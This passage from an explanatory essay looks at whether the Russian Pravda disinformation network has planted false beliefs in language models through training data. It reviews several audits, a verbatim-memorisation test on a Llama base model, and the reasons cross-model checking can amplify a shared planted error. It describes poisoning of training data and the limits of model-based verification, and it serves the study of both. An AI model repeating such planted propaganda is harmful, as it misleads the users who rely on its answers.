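Their results suggest that users rarely encounter these claims, but don't rule out planted beliefs. The chatbots could search the web, and the researchers couldn't tell which parts of an answer came from training. They looked for the network's influence mainly in citations, which a belief learned in training would not produce. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other 17 answers that supported false claims could reflect other websites, ordinary errors or training data.

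The narrow questions don't settle the matter either. By the counting argument, planted beliefs form most easily on topics where true statements are scarce, and searches on those topics also find little reliable coverage. Alyukov and colleagues also think different chatbots are unlikely to make up the same false answer, but the studies of shared errors greatly weaken this argument. A better argument against a belief common to all four chatbots is that, in their data, Gemini alone gave about 14 of the 21 supporting answers.

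Later audits have produced very different rates, largely because their questions differed. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* describes a 2026 study by the think tank Demos, which tested models from five companies on claims from another sanctioned Russian organisation. In 16.6% of cases, the answers used its material in a way that could spread the propaganda, and 52% of answers rejected or rebutted the claims. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of their answers. GDI, which tracks disinformation, attributes this to web search. The two models' answers may have matched because both had just retrieved the same pages, in which case the result is not evidence of a shared belief.

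Testing models with web search switched off would help show whether their false answers come from memory or retrieval. The blogger ndurner informally put some of NewsGuard's questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, with and without search, and could not reproduce the false answers either way. The test covered only these two models, both from OpenAI.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, comes closest to a systematic memory test. The group found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It then gave a 405-billion-parameter Llama base model the first sentence of known articles and checked whether the model continued them word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the group could not test the Pravda network's own material.

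The model reproduced, almost verbatim, a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although the archive had nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes from this that a page in Common Crawl doesn't always reach a model. That may be true, but models seldom reproduce text that appeared only once or twice in training, so the training data could still have included these pages. A model that can reproduce the RT article may also say its claims are false when a user asks about them.

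Models with more recent training data would allow a better test. Researchers could switch off search and ask models from several companies about claims that first appeared on Pravda sites, comparing models whose training data ends before the claims were published with models whose data ends after. Such claims may be hard to find, because the network mostly copies and translates other pro-Kremlin sources. The claims can also spread beyond the network's own sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda domains on Wikipedia, which many developers include in their corpora, although a link doesn't put the claim into the text.

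### Checking a document against a model

Some systems check a retrieved document against what the model remembers, or ask a second model whether the document is correct. If a web page gives California as the larger state and both models agree, the claim can appear to have three independent sources, but the page and both models' beliefs may all come from the same planted text. *RAL2M* (2026), a paper on retrieval in service systems, warns that overlapping pretraining data makes models dependent on one another, and that a vote can amplify an error when several weak but similar models outvote a stronger one. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.
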